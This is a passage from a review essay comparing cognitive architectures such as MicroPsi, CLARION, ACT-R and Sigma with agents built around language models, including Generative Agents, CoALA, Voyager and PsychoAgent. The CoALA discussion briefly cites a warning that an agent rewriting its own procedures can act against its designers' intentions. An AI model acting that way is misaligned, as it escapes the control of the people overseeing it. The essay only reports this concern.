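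No experiment supports Mikeda and Goertzel's proposal. They call it an architectural synthesis with partial formalisation, not a complete implemented system, and their two agents are worked examples on paper. The obvious test, modelled on Dörner and Starker's, would have users talk to the same language model both with the motivational layer running and with its modulators fixed, without knowing which was which.

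### CLARION's two levels

CLARION separates what a person can do from what a person can state. In Sun, Wilson and Lynch (2015), in *Emotion*, the architecture has four subsystems, each with a lower level of implicit knowledge and an upper level of explicit knowledge:

| Subsystem | What it does |
|---|---|
| Action-centred | Chooses physical and mental actions |
| Non-action-centred | Stores general knowledge and reasons with it |
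| Motivational | Holds implicit drives and explicit goals |
| Metacognitive | Monitors and adjusts the other three |

When CLARION chooses an action, a neural network at the lower level estimates how good each option is in the current situation, while the upper level uses explicit rules to identify suitable actions. The system then follows one level or the other at random, with set probabilities. Rewards gradually improve the network's estimates. CLARION can extract explicit rules from what the network has learned, so it can acquire a skill before it has any rule for it. It can also turn explicit rules into implicit skill.

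CLARION learns explicit rules from skills it has already acquired, so a programmer doesn't have to supply that knowledge first, although someone still has to decide what the network can perceive and do. Soar's chunking instead starts with explicit reasoning and makes it fast.

### Drives, goals and metacognitive control

CLARION has 17 primary drives. Some are bodily, such as food, water and sleep. Others are social, such as fairness, honour, autonomy, and recognition and achievement. Sun and colleagues divide them into drives to approach something, drives to avoid something, and drives that do both. The strength of drive *d* is

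*ds_d* = *gain_u* × *gain_s* × *gain_d* × *stimulus_d* × *deficit_d* + *baseline_d*

One gain applies to all drives, one to drives of the same type (approach or avoidance), and one to this drive alone. The stimulus is how relevant the situation is to the drive, and the deficit is the perceived shortage. For example, if all gains are 1 and the baseline is 0.05, an agent with a food deficit of 0.8 and a stimulus of 0.5 has a food drive of 0.45. If the stimulus is zero, the drive falls to 0.05, however hungry the agent is.

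MicroPsi's urge depends only on the shortage, so a hungry agent in an empty field has a strong reason to look for food. In CLARION, the same agent would have little drive to do so unless "stimulus" covered more than food it can see or smell. But CLARION's rule accounts for how the smell of a bakery can make a slightly hungry person want to eat.

CLARION's drives influence actions through goals. The metacognitive subsystem scores each possible goal by multiplying the strength of each drive by the goal's relevance to it, then adding the results. Suppose the agent has a hunger drive of 0.45 and a danger-avoidance drive of 0.3. "Find food" has a relevance of 0.9 to hunger and none to danger, while "stay hidden" has a relevance of 0.9 to danger and none to hunger. The goals then score 0.405 and 0.27. CLARION converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a goal at random. With a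 randomness setting of 0.1, it would choose food about 79% of the time, whereas MicroPsi always picks its strongest motive.

The metacognitive subsystem also generates the reward signals for learning, filters input, and can interrupt ongoing work. It can change the gains on drives, for example making an agent less fearful in general by turning down the gain on all avoidance drives. This is close to what Sloman's group called meta-management, the control over one's own thinking, but it extends to the drives as well.

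### Emotion and bullying in CLARION

Like MicroPsi, CLARION has no emotion module. Sun and colleagues argue that a sufficiently complete architecture should already be a model of emotion, without major additions. They start from reactive affect, a fast, implicit response that depends on how strong the active drives are and how likely the available actions are to satisfy them:

| | Good prospects | Poor prospects |
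|---|---|---|
| Strong drives | Highly positive to slightly negative | Slightly to very negative |
| Weak drives | Positive | Neither very positive nor very negative |

Elation comes from a strong approach drive with good prospects, and anxiety from a strong avoidance drive with fairly poor ones. The agent then uses slower, explicit appraisal to work out the cause, the likely consequences and how much control it has. This process labels the feeling and produces a recommended goal. Someone anxious about an election might volunteer for a candidate to address the problem, or turn off the television to relieve the anxiety.

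Wilson and Sun used this model in 2014 to simulate how victims of school bullying react. In the model, a threatened pupil has strong avoidance drives and few actions that seem likely to work, so affect is very negative. Appraisal and the resulting goals then determine how the pupil copes. According to Sun and colleagues, the simulation captured the victims' emotional dynamics and offered an explanation of how they appraise events and choose coping strategies. They report no figures for how often the simulated choices matched those of real pupils, so the simulation mainly shows that the model can represent the problem.

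CLARION has broader support outside emotion. Sun's group has used it to account for data on skill learning, reasoning and how people's performance suffers under pressure. Sun and colleagues fairly criticize Bach's model for lacking extensive validation against psychological data. But *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* points out that CLARION's coverage of motivation is rudimentary by its own account, and regards MicroPsi as the more detailed treatment of where goals come from.

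### What each does with words

The island game does not involve language. People and PSI agents both play it by steering a robot and handling objects. Bach's *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* has a chapter on "language and future avenues", which suggests that language was still largely future work in 2009. He later extended MicroPsi's motivation model to conversational agents, and Mikeda and Goertzel took two of their modulators from that version.

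Sun and colleagues' account of emotion includes words only as labels. "Elation" is a node at the explicit level that reasoning can activate after the implicit response has begun. This plausibly explains why people sometimes feel something before they can name it. The account does not cover composing a sentence about the feeling, or understanding somebody else's.

Mikeda and Goertzel can assume fluent language because a language model supplies it. The motivational layer first selects an abstract act, such as empathising or asking for clarification, and the system then produces text. The language model can also suggest acts to consider. Selecting the act first leaves a record of why the agent spoke, which is hard to get from the language model alone. But the record shows only which act the agent selected. A reply logged as empathy may still sound cold, and the agent could detect this only from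 the user's reaction.

Perception is the harder part. Before any urge can arise, the system has to judge from the student's message how far the level of nurturing or competence has fallen below target. Mikeda and Goertzel give equations for nearly everything that follows from those levels, but none for estimating them from the message.

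## ACT-R and the Common Model of Cognition

ACT-R began as a theory of human memory. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, first proposed it in 1976, and he and Christian Lebiere later developed it with a large community of users. Its main strength is predicting how long people take to do a task and where they make mistakes. PSI and CLARION derive an agent's goals from its needs, but for most of ACT-R's history, whoever built a model in it also supplied the goal. Other researchers added emotion much later. In 2017 the designers of ACT-R, Soar and a newer architecture called Sigma described what their systems had in common, which did not include emotion.

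### Buffers and rules

ACT-R has separate modules for vision, hearing, hand movements, speech, the current goal and declarative memory, which stores facts. The modules work in parallel. Each one puts its current result in a small store called a buffer. Production rules can read these buffers but have no other access to the modules.

ACT-R compares all its rules with the buffers at once, but only one rule acts at a time. That rule may change the goal, retrieve a fact from memory, shift attention or start a movement. Soar also selects one operator at a time, but all its matching rules act together. ACT-R's stricter limit explains why people can't do mental addition and multiplication together as fast as either one alone.

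When several rules match, ACT-R usually picks the one with the highest utility, which estimates from past experience how likely the rule is to lead to the goal and how long that will take. Random noise sometimes makes ACT-R pick another rule, which causes errors but also lets it try newer strategies. ACT-R can also merge two consecutive rules if the first retrieves a fact. Someone who keeps recalling that 3 + 4 = 7 may end up with a rule that writes 7 directly.

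### Which room number comes to mind

ACT-R stores each fact as a chunk. When a rule requests a fact, the chunk with the highest activation wins:

activation = base level + context − mismatch + noise

The base level depends on how often and how recently the chunk has been used. If *tₖ* is the number of seconds since its *k*th use, then

base level = ln(Σ *tₖ*^(−0.5))

The context term adds activation from whatever the person is attending to, and the mismatch term lowers the activation of chunks that only partly fit the request.

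Suppose a hotel has moved a guest to a different room. She used her first room number five times, all about 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) ago, and heard the new number once, 625 seconds ago. The old number has a base level of ln(5 × 0.01) = −3.00 and the new one ln(0.04) = −3.22. If the noise setting is 0.5 and nothing else distinguishes the two, she will recall the old number about 61% of the time. If she then sees a sign for the new wing, and this adds 1 to the new number's activation, raising it to −2.22, she will recall the new number about 83% of the time.

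Activation also determines retrieval time, which is a scaling factor multiplied by e^(−activation). With a factor of 0.05 seconds, the new number takes 0.46 seconds to retrieve and the old one takes 1 second.

Anderson derived these equations by asking what a memory system should do. A fact used often and recently is more likely to be useful again, so base-level activation estimates the odds that the person will need it. This "rational analysis" is the R in ACT-R. On this view, forgetting is mostly a sensible response to information going out of date.

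Every step in an ACT-R model takes a definite time, so every model predicts how long a task will take. Anderson and Lebiere reported that undergraduates in their classes had built models that predicted people's absolute response times without adjusting any numbers to fit. That is stronger evidence than a close fit obtained by adjustment. ACT-R cannot hold a long list of digits read out at one per second, and Anderson and Lebiere counted this as a success because people can't either without special training. They were less comfortable about language, because it was still an open question whether ACT-R could process sentences as fast as people do.

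### How a child might learn "kept"

Niels Taatgen and Anderson used ACT-R to model how children learn the English past tense. Many children first say "kept", then "keeped" for a while, and later "kept" again. The model starts with two strategies. It can try to recall the verb's past tense, or it can recall another verb's past tense and copy the pattern. With practice, ACT-R turns the copying into a general rule that adds "-ed". The rule works for so many verbs that its utility rises, and the model starts to produce errors such as "keeped". Meanwhile, it continues to receive irregular forms as input, and their activation rises until the model again recalls them instead of applying the rule.

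The model learns from words presented at roughly their real frequencies, and nobody corrects its mistakes. It also explains why irregular verbs tend to be common, since a rare irregular form would never gain enough activation for the model to recall it. But it only turns single verbs into past tenses and does not build sentences.

### The Newell Test

In 1980 and again in 1990, Newell listed 13 requirements that a theory of the human mind should meet. In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere condensed the lists to 12 requirements, called the result the Newell Test, and applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism. They used the term "classical connectionism" for neural networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the strengths of their connections, in the style David Rumelhart and James McClelland popularized in the 1980s.

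Anderson and Lebiere had first planned to give letter grades to ACT-R alone. Reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory. They thought it wrong to grade their own theory competitively against another, so they ranked each theory's performance on a criterion against its performance on the others. Each theory received one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". These are the grades most relevant to joining language, knowledge and a sense of self in one system:

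| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language | Better | Worse | Networks had a coherent general approach; ACT-R had scattered models of parsing, word endings and metaphor |
| Vast knowledge | Worse | Mixed | New learning in a network can overwrite old; nobody had tested ACT-R with anything near human knowledge |
| Integration of knowledge | Worse | Mixed | ACT-R had small demonstrations of inference and analogy; networks had fewer |
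| Learning | Better | Better | Networks were stronger on perception and movement, ACT-R on lists and problem solving |
| Self-awareness | Worse | Worse | Neither explained subliminal perception or people's knowledge of their own thinking |

The grades for language therefore mean that it was one of connectionism's stronger areas and one of ACT-R's weaker ones, not that networks handled it better than ACT-R. Anderson and Lebiere suggested testing language by having a system read a passage and answer questions about it, and thought networks were far from ready for that. The best they could cite was work such as Jeffrey Elman's. He had trained a small network to predict plausible continuations of sentences with several embedded clauses. Language models later learned from a similar task on vastly more text.

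Emotion is not among the 12 criteria. One commentator, Petros Gelepithis, who had included emotion in his own list in 1999, criticised the omission. Anderson and Lebiere agreed that adding it would be well justified. They had kept to Newell's list because they wanted a manageable number of criteria from an outside authority. They also named emotion and motivation among the areas where ACT-R lacked adequate mechanisms, and admitted that they had no analysis of how its goals served biological needs.

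### What the critics said

The Newell test rewards a theory for breadth. Taatgen, in *Poppering the Newell test*, objected that it gives too little weight to what a theory rules out. A general-purpose computer can in principle reproduce any behaviour, including behaviour no human has ever shown, so a theory should also specify what people cannot do. He thought his own past-tense model met this requirement in one respect, since ACT-R would not allow a language in which common verbs are regular and rare ones irregular. Anderson and Lebiere recommended his stricter versions of the criteria. They still considered it too early to call any theory true or false, and recalled Simon's remark that he wanted to find out how a theory was wrong and how to improve it.

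Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist, doubted that evidence could support an architecture at all. He compared architectures to programming languages, which get no credit when somebody writes a good program in them. He argued that any system that learns from noisy examples needs more data to learn an exception than a rule, so the frequency of irregular verbs should not count in favour of ACT-R. Richard Young, a psychologist, offered a partial answer in his own commentary. He called a model "compliant" if its behaviour is mostly determined by the architecture, and argued that the architecture deserves credit only for compliant models. What is easy for people should then also be easy for the architecture. Anderson and Lebiere preferred this to their own criterion of flexible behaviour, though they noted that Young had not defined exactly what makes one model more compliant than another.

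McClelland and three colleagues criticized ACT-R's past-tense model for missing what irregular verbs share with regular ones. In English, 59% of irregular past tenses end in a "d" or "t" sound, so "kept" is partly regular. A network can use the same connections to add the final sound to both "liked" and "kept". In ACT-R, only one rule produces the answer, so an irregular verb gains nothing from resembling the regular ones. Anderson and Lebiere accepted that the model's treatment of sounds was not detailed enough and believed that a newer ACT-R model of phonology could solve the problem, but nobody had yet combined the two models.

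Two other critics, Asim Roy and Paul Verschure, wanted a system to acquire its knowledge from experience, without a designer's help. They also faulted connectionism, because researchers choose each network's design or the answers it has to learn. But Anderson and Lebiere conceded that this was ACT-R's weakest point compared with connectionism, since a modeller has to specify more before learning can begin. DAYDREAMER and NL-Soar had also depended on hand-written knowledge.

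### Feelings as terms in an equation

Ion Juvina and colleagues added emotion to ACT-R by changing its activation equation. They started from the theory of core affect, which describes how good or bad a person feels and how energised they are before they name any emotion. In *Emotion in the Common Model of Cognition*, Larue, West and colleagues (2018) explain that each chunk gains two learned values, valuation and arousal. ACT-R computes them from its existing reward signals and its record of how the chunk has been used, then adds them to the chunk's activation.

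Suppose the hotel guest received wonderful news in her first room, and the two terms together add 1 to the activation of that room's number. The old number's activation rises from −3.00 to −2.00, just above the new number's −2.22. She will recall the wrong number about 61% of the time, even with the sign in front of her.

The model accounts for how well people remember positive and negative words after different delays. A related ACT-R model reproduces human results on a task with more information than anyone could memorise. It selects what to keep by emotional value, which works better than trying to keep everything. In another model, a feeling that the first answer is right determines how much longer the system thinks. Larue and colleagues, who include Juvina, do not report how closely any of these models matched the data.

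This approach needs very few new mechanisms and fits the way ACT-R already learns. It explains how feelings can bias memory, but its two numbers cannot distinguish anger from fear, since both are unpleasant and energised. A model also needs some form of appraisal to tell them apart.

### Thirst and unfair offers

ACT-R/Φ, described in *A hybrid cognitive architecture with primal affect and physiology* (Dancy, 2019), gives ACT-R a simulated body by connecting it to HumMod, a model of human physiology that represents organs and hormones. The modules between the two are based on neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp's theory that evolutionarily old brain circuits produce basic kinds of affect. For example, the SEEKING module responds to needs such as thirst, and the FEAR module responds to threats such as a painful shock. Stress hormones change the amount of noise in memory and rule selection. The system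 also links affect to particular sights, sounds and memories, so a frightened agent more readily recalls other times it was afraid.

SEEKING changes the utility of rules. Leaving out noise, the equation simplifies to

new utility = old utility + ln(*S*) + *r*

*S* is the strength of the need, from 0 to 1, and *r* is the largest reward the agent expects, which the modeller sets. If *r* is 1.4, a strong thirst of 0.8 adds 1.18 to a rule's utility, while a weak thirst of 0.2 subtracts 0.21.

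Dancy tested the system on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses. If the offer is refused, neither gets anything. The model judges whether an offer is fair, either by recalling past experience or by working it out, then retrieves a decision. Dancy first adjusted the model to match how often people accept various divisions of money, and the best version explained 97% of the variation. He then turned on the affect system and simulated an earlier experiment. In that experiment, researchers had made some volunteers thirsty with a salt-water infusion and offered them an eighth of a drink of water, with the rest going to the other player.

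| | People who accepted | Model's acceptance rate | Value of *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | 50% | 48.9% | 1.4 |
| Not thirsty | 27% | 26.2% | 1.75 |

The match is close, but Dancy chose *r* separately for each condition. With one adjustable number for each percentage, a good fit is weak evidence that the mechanism is right. The human result is also uncertain. Dancy notes that the volunteers' measured physiological thirst made no statistically significant difference to their choices, although those who accepted reported feeling thirstier. In the model, however, the physiological change drives the effect.

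A better test would check a prediction that Dancy did not fit to data. If the other player keeps only slightly more than half of the water, the model accepts 81% of offers when thirsty and 53% otherwise. Dancy also acknowledges that the architecture does not specify in enough detail how deliberate appraisal, such as asking oneself "how do I feel?", affects the rest of the system.

### What ACT-R, Soar and Sigma share

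In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published a "standard model of the mind", later renamed the Common Model of Cognition. It is a set of assumptions shared by Soar, ACT-R and Sigma rather than a runnable program. It assumes that a human-like mind has perception, movement, a working memory, and separate long-term memories for facts and skills. The mind selects one action per cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in people, and longer reasoning consists of many cycles. Memories contain symbols with numbers attached, such as ACT-R's activations. Learning happens gradually, as a by-product of doing things. The aim is to behave sensibly with limited time and memory, rather than to find the best possible answer.

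Rosenbloom, one of Soar's creators, developed Sigma at the University of Southern California. Sigma represents knowledge as numerical functions over variables, so one mechanism can handle both symbolic rules and probabilities. Sigma makes its simplest appraisals by monitoring its own processing, whereas EMA inspects a plan. Expectedness measures surprise, desirability compares the current state with the goal, and familiarity records how often something has occurred. Surprise and desirability help direct attention, including visual attention. Sigma can also learn from its appraisals over time, so their effects can persist somewhat, like a mood.

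### A working group without a consensus

The 2018 working group on emotion, Larue and colleagues, included Rosenbloom, Juvina, Dancy and Dean Petters from the University of Birmingham, where Sloman had developed CogAff. They described their paper as a first attempt to identify what their models shared, not as a consensus. They began from Damasio's claim that rational behaviour is impossible without emotion, and did not answer Sloman's objection to it.

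The group found several places where emotion could fit into the Common Model. Affect can be one of the numbers attached to a memory, and the usual learning mechanisms can adjust it. It can help a mind with limited capacity decide what deserves attention. The group also thought that emotion should contribute to decisions without producing actions on its own. The main disagreements concerned where to put affect and what it should change:

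| Model | Where affect is represented | What it influences |
|---|---|---|
| Juvina's core affect | In the existing activation equation | Mainly the retrieval of facts |
| ACT-R/Φ | In separate modules linked to a simulated body | Retrieval of facts and choice of rules |
| Sigma | In the architecture's monitoring of itself | Attention, memory retrieval and decisions |

ACT-R also had no way of its own to set the value of rewards. It learns from them which rules to prefer, but the modeller has to decide how much each success is worth. Larue and colleagues argue that this valuation is essentially emotional, so a theory of emotion should help determine it. They also cite a warning from Robert West, a member of the group, and his co-author Young that a production system has trouble responding intelligently to unexpected interruptions unless other modules work in parallel outside it. Simon's interrupt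 had also depended on a separate monitoring process.

In 2024, Rosenbloom, Laird, Lebiere and colleagues proposed adding two linked modules to the Common Model, one for emotion and one for assessing the system's own thinking. The new modules would connect to all the existing parts.

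## Architectures built around learned models since 2022

After decades of work on memory and timing, ACT-R's designers still counted language among its weaker areas. Language models have roughly the opposite strengths. They write fluent text on almost any subject but retain nothing between calls, so any information they need about the past has to be in the prompt, the text they receive as input. Programmers compensated with control code that stores experiences, retrieves the useful ones, and decides when to call the model and what to do with its answer. Soar and ACT-R had done similar jobs with fixed mechanisms.

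In Soar, a goal is a structure in working memory, and in PSI or CLARION, a drive is a number that persists from one decision to the next. In an agent built around a language model, a goal or drive may be only a sentence in the prompt, which the agent can lose or overwrite. It is also unclear in each case whether the added components improve any measured result.

### A town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes Smallville, a simulated town of 25 inhabitants in the style of the video game The Sims. The researchers wrote a paragraph about each inhabitant's job, character and relationships, and the language model GPT-3.5 generated everything the inhabitants did and said.

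Each agent has a memory stream, a list of dated sentences about what it has seen and done. The list soon becomes too long for a prompt, so the program ranks the memories and includes only the best:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and falls by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the memory enters the list. It is prompted to rate how poignant the event is, with brushing one's teeth as an example of the low end and a break-up as an example of the high end. For relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It then rescales each component so that the lowest value among the agent's memories becomes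 0 and the highest becomes 1.

Suppose somebody asks Isabella, who works in the café, about a party, and she has only three memories. With made-up values, the ranking looks like this (rescaled values in brackets):

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out the pastries | 1 | 0.995 (1) | 2 (0) | 0.2 (0.14) | 1.14 |
| Planning a party with Maria | 24 | 0.887 (0.48) | 6 (1) | 0.8 (1) | 2.48 |
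| Finding the refrigerator empty | 48 | 0.786 (0) | 3 (0.25) | 0.1 (0) | 0.25 |

ACT-R also ranks memories by recency and context, but it counts every past use of a memory, whereas Smallville's formula uses only the latest retrieval. Recency scores fall by only about a fifth over two days, but here the rescaling stretches that difference to the full range from 0 to 1.

Park and colleagues added reflection because raw observations were not enough for some questions. One example is a user asking Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with. Without reflection, Klaus names his neighbour Wolfgang because they meet most often, though they never have a real conversation. With reflection, he chooses Maria, who shares his interest in research. Once the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, the program shows the model the latest 100 memories and asks which questions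 they could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for conclusions with supporting evidence, and stores these in the memory stream.

Without a plan, a model that picks only a plausible next action has Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one. To prevent this, the model first drafts the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hours, and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. At every time step, the program gives the model the agent's new observations and prompts it to decide whether the agent should react or continue with its plan. This check serves the same purpose as Simon's interrupt, but the model evaluates whatever the agent sees, and events don't have to cross a threshold.

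### Removing the parts

Park and colleagues interviewed the agents after two simulated days, asking about their characters, memories, plans, likely reactions and conclusions. The agents answered with the full architecture and again with parts of their memory switched off. Crowdworkers who had watched a replay of an agent's life also wrote answers in its voice. One hundred people then ranked the answers by believability, and a rating system designed for video-game players converted the ranks into scores:

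| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version without any memories. This test removed only the mechanism and kept the language and the character the same. Neither PARRY nor the army's virtual humans were tested this way. The comparison may understate the benefit, because the reduced versions drew on memories from a life that the full architecture had produced.

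The test scores also do not fully separate the contributions of planning and reflection, because Park and colleagues never removed planning without also removing reflection. They describe the gap between the best and worst versions as eight standard deviations, but these are standard deviations of the estimated scores, which shrink as more people vote. The figure therefore greatly exaggerates how far apart the answers seemed to any one person. Believability is also a lenient measure, as RANDOM-PARRY had shown.

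### A party that four guests forgot to plan for

At the start of the simulation, only Isabella intended to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two days later, 12 other agents had heard about it, and five of them came. Of the seven who did not come, three had other commitments, including a painter who was preparing for a show. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go that day.

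These four agents show the weakness of storing a goal only as text. The program has no mechanism that keeps an intention active until the agent has carried it out or given it up. For an agent to attend the party, a sentence about it has to be in the prompt when the model plans the agent's day, and the model then has to act on it. Isabella's interests also shifted. Other agents suggested ideas for the party, including a Shakespeare reading, and she rarely refused. She later told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that the training that makes language models polite also made the agents too cooperative.

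Generative Agents also represents feelings as text. The description of one agent, Maria, mentions her crush on Klaus, and she invites him to the party. The closest thing to a separate emotional state is each memory's importance score, which affects what the agent recalls and when it reflects. But the language model sets each score once, and no mood or need changes it afterwards.

### Language models as production systems

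Generative Agents was one of many agent designs that appeared at about the same time, each with its own terms. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shared vocabulary, CoALA, which draws heavily on Soar.

"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" compares language models to production rules, which were first used to rewrite strings of symbols. The rule XYZ → XWZ, for example, replaces Y with W when it stands between X and Z. Calling a language model on a prompt X to get a continuation Y is like applying the rule X → XY, except that many continuations are possible and the model gives each a probability, P(Y | X). Prompting methods are then sequences of such rules. In self-critique, the model adds an answer A to a question Q, then a criticism C, then a revised answer, so the string grows from Q to QA, QAC and QACA.

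A rule-based system needs a procedure for choosing which rule to apply, such as Soar's decision cycle. Sumers and colleagues argue that similar control could turn language models into agents. The analogy between rule-based systems and language models works well for inputs and outputs but less well for the processing between them, because nobody can read and correct a model's weights as they can a Soar rule.

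In CoALA, working memory consists of variables that persist between calls to the language model, including the agent's active goals. The code builds each prompt from some of these variables and stores the model's answer in others. Long-term memory holds experiences, facts and skills, and the skills include the model's weights and the agent's code. During each decision cycle, the agent can use retrieval and reasoning to propose and evaluate actions. It then selects one, which may change the outside world or the agent's long-term memory.

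Sumers and colleagues apply these terms to five agents:

| Agent | What it can add to long-term memory | How it chooses what to do |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, which controls a kitchen robot | Nothing | Rates 551 fixed skills for usefulness and feasibility |
| ReAct, which uses websites and text games | Nothing | Reasons once, then acts |
| Voyager, which plays Minecraft | Skills, as program code | Sets itself a task, writes code for it and revises the code if it fails |
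| Generative Agents | Experiences and conclusions | Plans the day and adjusts the plan |
| Tree of Thoughts, which solves puzzles | Nothing | Searches through several lines of reasoning |

Voyager's skill library comes closest to Soar's chunking. When its code for a task works, Voyager saves it as a skill that later skills can use. For instance, its code for fighting a zombie can call its code for making a stone sword. Soar derives a chunk from its own reasoning, whereas Voyager tests its code by running it. Sumers and colleagues cite a comparison of Voyager with and without the library as evidence that the library matters. They also warn that an agent that rewrites its own procedures can introduce bugs or act against its designers' intentions.

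The CoALA paper reports no experiment on the framework itself. Its vocabulary still caught on, and *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory. The 2026 paper objects, however, that CoALA does not give facts and experiences different rules for updating or forgetting. For example, a fact about a training method should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it turns out to be part of a pattern.

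CoALA stores goals persistently in working memory, but it has no component for drives or emotions that could produce them. Sumers and colleagues considered whether a future model might do without most of the code by simulating memory, evaluation and choice within a very long prompt or inside its own network.

### Old mechanisms, new builders

Researchers in different traditions have repeatedly and independently arrived at the same combinations of process and representation. These combinations, called cognitive design patterns, are one way to study agents built around language models. If current agents lack a pattern that many older architectures needed, they may have problems later. The cycle of proposing, evaluating and selecting actions has already reappeared in current agents.

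Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared mechanisms from ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for running agents and 42 more specialised systems. For each match, they recorded whether the modern builders credited the older work and graded how much of the mechanism was present, from a shared label such as "reflection" to a working process that changes its future behaviour according to results.

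Fan and Lan found that modern agents have substantial versions of adaptive memory, recovery from failure and skill learning, often because their builders reached similar solutions independently. The main gaps are in the connections between mechanisms. Fan and Lan found modern examples of each step in Soar's route from an impasse to a new rule, but no system that joined them all. They also found no system that fully combined lasting intentions with a procedure for reconsidering them, which might have helped the four guests who didn't come to Isabella's party. Another gap is the use of uncertainty to decide how much effort to spend, when to interrupt and when to stop, although Simon's 1967 theory had already dealt with interrupting and stopping.

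Nobody has independently checked Fan and Lan's grades, and Fan and Lan do not claim that filling the gaps would improve performance. Their comparison also largely leaves out affect. The ten architectures do not include PSI or CogAff, and Fan and Lan single out CLARION's two levels of knowledge rather than its drives.

A builder could also ignore this history and let language models search for good agent designs. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that this would give up interpretability and existing knowledge about which designs suit which problems.

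### PsychoAgent and the electricity bill

*PsychoAgent* (Amanlou, Abed Azad and colleagues, 2026) keeps a persistent record of a language-model agent's stress, sadness, anger and other states outside the prompt, each on a scale from 0 to 10. After each step, the language model proposes changes to these levels and the program applies a tenth of each, so a proposed rise of 5 in stress adds 0.5. The levels resemble the stored needs in the conversational version of OpenPsi. But the language model receives them only as part of its prompt, so they still influence decisions through text.

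Every significant event leaves a factual memory and an affective one, which records what the event meant to the agent. Each affective memory has a salience from 0 to 1. To choose which of these to give the model, the program finds the 30 that best match the current situation, then keeps the ten with the highest salience. The first step should exclude intense but irrelevant memories, and the second can rank a painful, relevant memory above others that match the wording slightly better. Juvina's ACT-R model was designed for a similar purpose, but it added feeling directly to a memory's activation.

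In one test scenario, a teacher called Sara finds a late notice for the electricity bill. Her husband Bob says it is not a big deal and goes back to a work call. Her affective memories include a winter from her childhood when the power went off while the adults argued about money. Amanlou and colleagues wrote three such scenarios, each with 36 affective memories, and marked ten of these as critical to the conflict. They then compared PsychoAgent with two simpler versions that also put 20 memories in the prompt:

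| Version | Critical memories retrieved | Average similarity to the situation | Average human rating, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PsychoAgent | 93% | 0.718 | 4.76 |
| Two memory stores, ranked by similarity only | 50% | 0.729 | 4.62 |
| One combined store, ranked by similarity only | 67% | 0.734 | 4.60 |

The test's set-up makes a high score in the first column almost inevitable. In Sara's scenario, the ten critical memories are also the ten to which Amanlou and colleagues had given the highest salience. The first step removes only six of the 36 memories, so ranking the rest by salience will recover nearly all the critical ones. A fairer test would have one group of people set the salience values and another decide, without seeing those values, which memories are critical.

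The human ratings avoid this problem. Five people scored 27 replies without knowing which version had produced them. The full version scored slightly higher on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Amanlou and colleagues point out that every prompt described the conflict openly, so even the simpler versions could write a reasonable reply. They suggest a harder test in which the cause of the conflict stays hidden for several turns.

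In a separate run of three simulated days, Sara's stress rose from 3 to about 8.1. At the end of each day, the program combined recent events and feelings into a dreamlike text that stayed in memory for the next day, a little like DAYDREAMER's stored daydreams. After the characters were prompted to reflect, the average salience of Sara's negative memories fell from about 0.88 to 0.52, while Bob's hardly changed. Amanlou and colleagues did not repeat the run without the stored feelings, so the run shows that the feelings persist but not that they improve the agent's behaviour. The stored levels are also separate from any representations of emotion inside the language model.

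### Soar in control, with a language model to consult

CoALA puts the language model at the centre of the agent. Several of Soar's developers have instead left Soar in control and used a language model as a source of knowledge. Rosie had needed a person to explain each new task, but a language model could supply some of that explanation.

*Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2022) describes a Soar agent built for a simulated office robot. The agent learned new tasks by combining a person's instructions with its own search, its experience of the environment and a language model's replies. Such replies may be sensible in general but wrong for a particular robot, such as a suggestion to put a mug in a dishwasher when the room has none.

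STARS, a later system, deals with this by collecting a range of replies from the language model and evaluating them before the agent acts on any. Kirk, Wray and colleagues, who describe it in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (2023), argue that careful prompting alone cannot produce knowledge that fits the robot's situation well enough. With STARS, the agent achieved 77–94% task completion after a single lesson, without human supervision. When a person could also indicate preferences, completion rose to 100%, and the person mostly had only to confirm or reject suggestions the agent had already checked.

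This is a measured benefit of placing the model inside an architecture, in a setting where success is easier to define than believability is. The agent's goals are explicit structures in Soar's working memory, so a bad reply from the model may suggest a wrong step without erasing the task. STARS does not use emotion.

*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes a wider role for the language model. The model would translate a person's words into symbols for the Soar agent, supply common-sense knowledge, and turn the agent's symbols back into words. The agent would check the model's replies against the current situation and decide what to do. The developers had a Soar agent running in a simulated home, but had done little to connect it to a language model.

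An architecture can also make the model cheaper to use. Running Smallville for two simulated days cost Park and colleagues thousands of dollars, because the agents called the model constantly. *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a custom architecture for kitchen tasks. The model writes general rules, such as what to do when the task is to find an object, and the architecture applies them in whatever kitchen the agent is in. In new surroundings, the model read and generated significantly less text with this approach than when it was asked for every action.

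### Language models that write the rules

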